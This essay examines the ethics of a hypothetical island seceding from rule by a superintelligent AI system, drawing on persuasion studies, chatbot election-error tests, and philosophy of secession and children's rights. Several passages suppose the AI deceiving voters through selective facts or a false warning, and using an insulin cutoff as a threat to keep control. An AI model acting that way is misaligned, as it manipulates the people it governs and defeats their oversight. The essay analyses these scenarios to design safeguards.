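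In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by having people and AI systems hold the same kind of typed conversation. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

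Some of this persuasion may be good. In most of these experiments, chatbots changed minds mainly by supplying facts, and voters who change their minds because of true and relevant facts are better informed. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the most persuasive settings also raised the share of inaccurate claims from 16 to nearly 30 per cent. A superintelligent system could avoid such errors and still mislead voters by choosing which facts to tell them, for example by giving them 20 accurate facts about South Sudan and none about Norway.

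Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed.

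In the island's count, leaving won by 24,000 votes, and 60,000 people did not vote. To cancel that lead through turnout alone, the system would have to bring out 40 per cent of the non-voters, far more than these experiments suggest is possible.

Changing minds would be easier. If 5 per cent of those who voted switched from leaving to staying, the vote would be a tie, and the Canadians moved about that much after one conversation. But only about a third of the effect on Americans remained a month later. If the islanders had their conversations a month before the vote and the effect faded at the same rate, about 4,000 people would switch their votes, and the island would still leave.

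AI could sway voters more or less in a real campaign than it did in these experiments. The researchers paid people to take part, and Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in a real campaign can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages. People may also hold firmer views about who should govern them than about psychedelic drugs. But islanders who ask the system about their illnesses and taxes every day would find it hard to ignore, and the system would be far more capable than any model in these studies.

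### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also mislead voters without trying to persuade them. On 2 November 2026, the day before the American midterm elections, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which describes a test of seven chatbots commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The group's founder gives the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

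About one in three answers from Claude were wrong, compared with one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, disputed parts of what NPR reported. Chatbots gave no usable answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

A superintelligent system would presumably get the date of the vote right, and voters could check it with the election office, but no office could confirm the system's forecast of how well hospitals would function after independence.

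### When the best forecast comes from the ruler

Suppose a voter thinks the hospitals have a 20 per cent chance of failing after independence, and the system then warns that they would fail. How much she should change her mind depends on the circumstances in which the system would give that warning.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her island would fail if it seceded, and an AI system warns her that it would. An honest but fallible system might give that warning in 95 out of 100 cases where failure was coming, and in 10 out of 100 where it wasn't. Its warning should raise her estimate to about 70 per cent. A system determined to keep the island would warn her in every case, so her estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If she thinks the two kinds of system are equally likely, her estimate should rise only to about 31 per cent.

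If voters distrust the system, they lose much of the value of the best forecast available, and patients may die because voters discounted an honest warning. But if voters believe whatever it predicts, a dishonest system can keep the island from seceding with a single false warning, and even an honest one will in effect decide the vote.

Britain had a milder version of this problem in 2016. The Treasury, whose ministers were campaigning to stay in the EU, forecast that a vote to leave would cause a year-long recession and put at least 500,000 people out of work. Campaigners for leaving called such warnings "Project Fear". The recession did not come, and unemployment fell. But the Treasury had also forecast that leaving would make Britain poorer in the long run by weakening trade, and most economists think it has. Voters who trusted or dismissed both forecasts would have been wrong about one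 of them, so it is better to check a forecaster's claims one at a time.

### Checking the forecast

Voters can check a forecast's individual claims only if the forecaster publishes its assumptions. The Scottish government's 2013 plan for independence assumed an oil price of about $113 a barrel. Few voters could have judged the plan's whole budget, but anyone could see that it depended on expensive oil. By January 2015, four months after Scots voted to stay in the United Kingdom, oil cost less than $50 a barrel.

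The system's forecast for the hospitals might similarly depend on how many nurses emigrated and whether the island could buy medicine. Some of these assumptions would be about the system's own choices. If it predicted that patients would die because it would stop selling them insulin, its forecast would also be a threat. Before the vote, the system should have to state what it would supply and at what price, and then base its forecast on those commitments.

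Rival forecasts help if they are independent. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of more than 3,000 AI-made guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often got races and candidates wrong because they relied on websites that seemed to be partly AI-made. Five forecasts that all drew on the system's figures would be no better than one. The islanders should commission at least one forecast from people who collected their own data from the wards. It would be cruder, but if it predicted a tenth as many deaths as the system did, voters would know to ask why.

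A citizens' assembly could question the system. Oregon has sometimes brought together about 20 randomly chosen voters to question both sides of a ballot measure for several days and write a short statement for the official voters' guide. Studies by the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read these statements knew more about the measure afterwards. The island could use a larger group of perhaps 100, with time to follow up evasive answers. However, the system would then have to win over only those 100 people, because others would trust what they wrote. The assembly could reduce this danger by limiting the system to written answers of human length and taking a day to check each one. That limit removed current models' advantage over trained debaters, but a superintelligent system might be able to persuade people in only 50 words.

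AI could also help voters if it were impartial. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned test of VoteMate, an assistant that uses nonpartisan sources to answer voters' questions about their ballots, but there are no results yet.

A second vote gives a false impression time to fade, unless the system repeats it every day. More importantly, voters will by then be able to check some predictions, such as how many doctors would sign contracts to stay.

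Published assumptions are probably the most useful of these safeguards, because the others work badly without them. Rival forecasters need them to find out why they disagree, an assembly needs them to ask good questions, and voters need them to see by the second vote which ones were wrong.

### The hermit's waiver

Better information does not help people who are too young to vote. With 4,000 births a year, about 72,000 of the island's residents would be under 18.

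In *Secession and Political Capacity*, Angell and Huseby imagine a woman without much money who moves to a hut in the woods, where she has food and water and bothers no one. They argue that she may secede and form a state of one. Under Altman and Wellman's theory, her state has to protect the human rights of everyone in it, including the rights to education and health care. She was educated before she left. She can waive her right to health care because competent adults may refuse treatment, at least for diseases that cannot spread to others. She needs no courts because she has nobody to quarrel with.

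Angell and Huseby extend this to groups of any size, as long as every member is an educated, competent adult who has waived health care. Such a state could last indefinitely by admitting more adults like them.

The argument does not apply to the whole island, because people who voted to stay have not waived any rights, and a majority cannot waive someone else's right to a doctor. If it did apply to everyone, the islanders could meet the condition of capacity by giving up hospitals instead of learning to run them.

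Children are a deeper problem, which Angell and Huseby do not discuss. The hermit's waiver is valid because the right is hers, she understands what she is giving up, and she has already had her schooling. A newborn has a right to care but cannot understand or waive it. Parents decide for the child, but they may not waive that right, much as a trustee may invest an inheritance cautiously or boldly but may not give it away.

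This limits how much the adults' own waivers could save. An island with 72,000 children needs midwives, laboratories, children's surgeons and people to train them. A health service with all of these would already have much of what adults need. A state that admitted only adults would avoid the problem, but it would depend on other countries to raise and educate its future citizens.

### What parents may refuse

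American law gives parents some freedom to limit their children's schooling. Wisconsin fined three Amish fathers for keeping their children out of high school. The Amish are a Christian community that lives apart from modern society and does without much of its technology. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. It found that eight years of school followed by practical training prepared children well for Amish life, and that one or two more years would add little.

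Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had mostly considered what the parents wanted. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that only one of the children had testified about her own views. In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this worry into a "right to an open future". He argued that adults should hold some of a child's rights in trust, so that she can still choose among different lives when she grows up.

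*Yoder* is a weak precedent for islanders who wanted to teach children nothing about AI. The case concerned a short period of schooling for a small community inside a larger country, and an Amish teenager who changed her mind could still enrol in an American college. After secession, the island's schools might be the only ones a child could reach. They should teach her enough mathematics, science and foreign languages to live in one of the system's territories if she later wanted to. They should also explain fairly why many people prefer the system's rule.

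Feinberg's idea also counts against the system. Children who grow up where a machine tries every case and writes every law have little chance of becoming judges or legislators. No upbringing keeps every future open, so neither side can claim that its own does. But adults can avoid completely closing off the other side's way of life to children.

Courts give parents less freedom over medical treatment. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about child labour, the US Supreme Court remarked that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children. American and British courts regularly order blood transfusions for children whose parents are Jehovah's Witnesses and refuse the treatment on religious grounds.

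Parents still do not have to accept everything doctors recommend. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal let a mother refuse a liver transplant for her toddler, although he was likely to die without it and the doctors expected the operation to succeed. Many lawyers and ethicists criticised the decision, and courts rarely allow such refusals. But few people object when a family moves from a city with an excellent hospital to a village an hour from any hospital, even though the move slightly raises their child's risk.

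Voting for a government with somewhat worse hospitals is like moving to that village. Refusing to let the system treat a particular girl whose leukaemia only it can cure is much more like refusing a transfusion. The islanders can defend only the first choice. Before seceding, they should arrange for the system to treat any child whom island doctors cannot save, either remotely or in one of its other territories. If parents refused for ideological reasons, an island court could overrule them.

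Such an agreement could prevent many of the extra deaths that secession would cause, but only if the system honored it. It would not help a baby who stopped breathing at night and died before anyone could reach the system.

### Leaving to found a less liberal state

Secession could take away children's freedoms as well as their hospitals. The island's majority might ban religious schools, or make it a crime to ask an AI for advice. Webb asks whether a liberal right to secede covers founding a state less liberal than the one people leave, and concludes that it depends on what liberalism is for.

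One kind of liberalism, which Webb associates with the philosopher Will Kymlicka, values people's ability to question and change how they live. On this view, a group may secede only if its members will have at least as much of that freedom afterwards. Another kind, which the political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends, mainly values tolerance of dissent. It lets a group live by illiberal rules, and even take those rules into a new state, as long as its members accept them and anyone can leave.

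An obvious objection to Kukathas's view is that a liberal state can protect people's freedom to leave a group within its borders but can do much less once the group has its own state. Webb replies that people who expect trouble can stay out of the new state or form a third one, and that other countries can impose sanctions. Webb also thinks that forcing a whole group to stay because it might later trap some of its members commits a definite injustice to prevent a possible one, like stealing a man's car to stop his reckless son from stealing it later.

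These replies are fairly convincing for adults, but they do not work for a six-year-old, who cannot refuse to join the new state and did not accept its rules. The comparison with the car also fails if the son is a passenger rather than a thief, because people may sometimes override a parent to protect a child.

So a liberal right to secede can allow a new state to have stricter rules for adults who accept them, as long as it gives children medical care, an education that makes other ways of life possible, and a real chance to leave when they grow up. These conditions do not fully resolve Webb's dilemma, since some illiberal groups want independence so that their children won't leave. But they exclude fewer groups than requiring the new state to be as liberal as the old one in every way.

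To have a real chance to leave, an 18-year-old would need an open border, a country willing to admit her, money for the first months, and qualifications that employers there accept. She should also be free to visit her parents afterwards. Roughly 85 per cent of Amish children eventually join the church. Many are probably content, but others may stay because leaving means starting again with only eight years of schooling and few friends outside.

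### People who never had a vote

Guaranteed care protects children from birth, and guaranteed schooling protects them from about the age of five, but the right to leave is of little use before adulthood. All three help people individually, and only another vote would let a generation change the government it grew up under.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He used life expectancy tables to calculate that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that people need lasting laws they can rely on, and that later generations benefit from what earlier ones built.

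Madison's objection matters on the island, where a specialist surgeon might need 15 years of training and few people would begin if the system could be back in five. Scheduling a vote every 20 years would avoid most of this problem. By the first vote, nearly 80,000 people who had been too young for the original referendum would have reached voting age. Most would probably prefer the government they grew up with, so they would tend to confirm the island's earlier choice. But the votes would still let a dissatisfied generation change course without first organising a movement.

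In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large public decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Within a few generations of secession, almost everyone born on the island would be a person who would never have existed under the system. Such a person could not say that secession had made her worse off, unless her life was so bad that it was not worth living.

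She could still complain if her government gave her no decent hospital or school, because she is entitled to these regardless of who would have existed otherwise. A fixed minimum can therefore protect future people even though they cannot claim they would have been better off under the system. A comparative standard has to rely instead on the idea, which Parfit found plausible, that it is worse if the people who will live have worse lives than other people would have had in their place.

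Children already alive when the island votes would exist whether or not it secedes, so either choice could make some of them worse off. If the islanders vote to keep the system, they should schedule another vote for the next generation as well.
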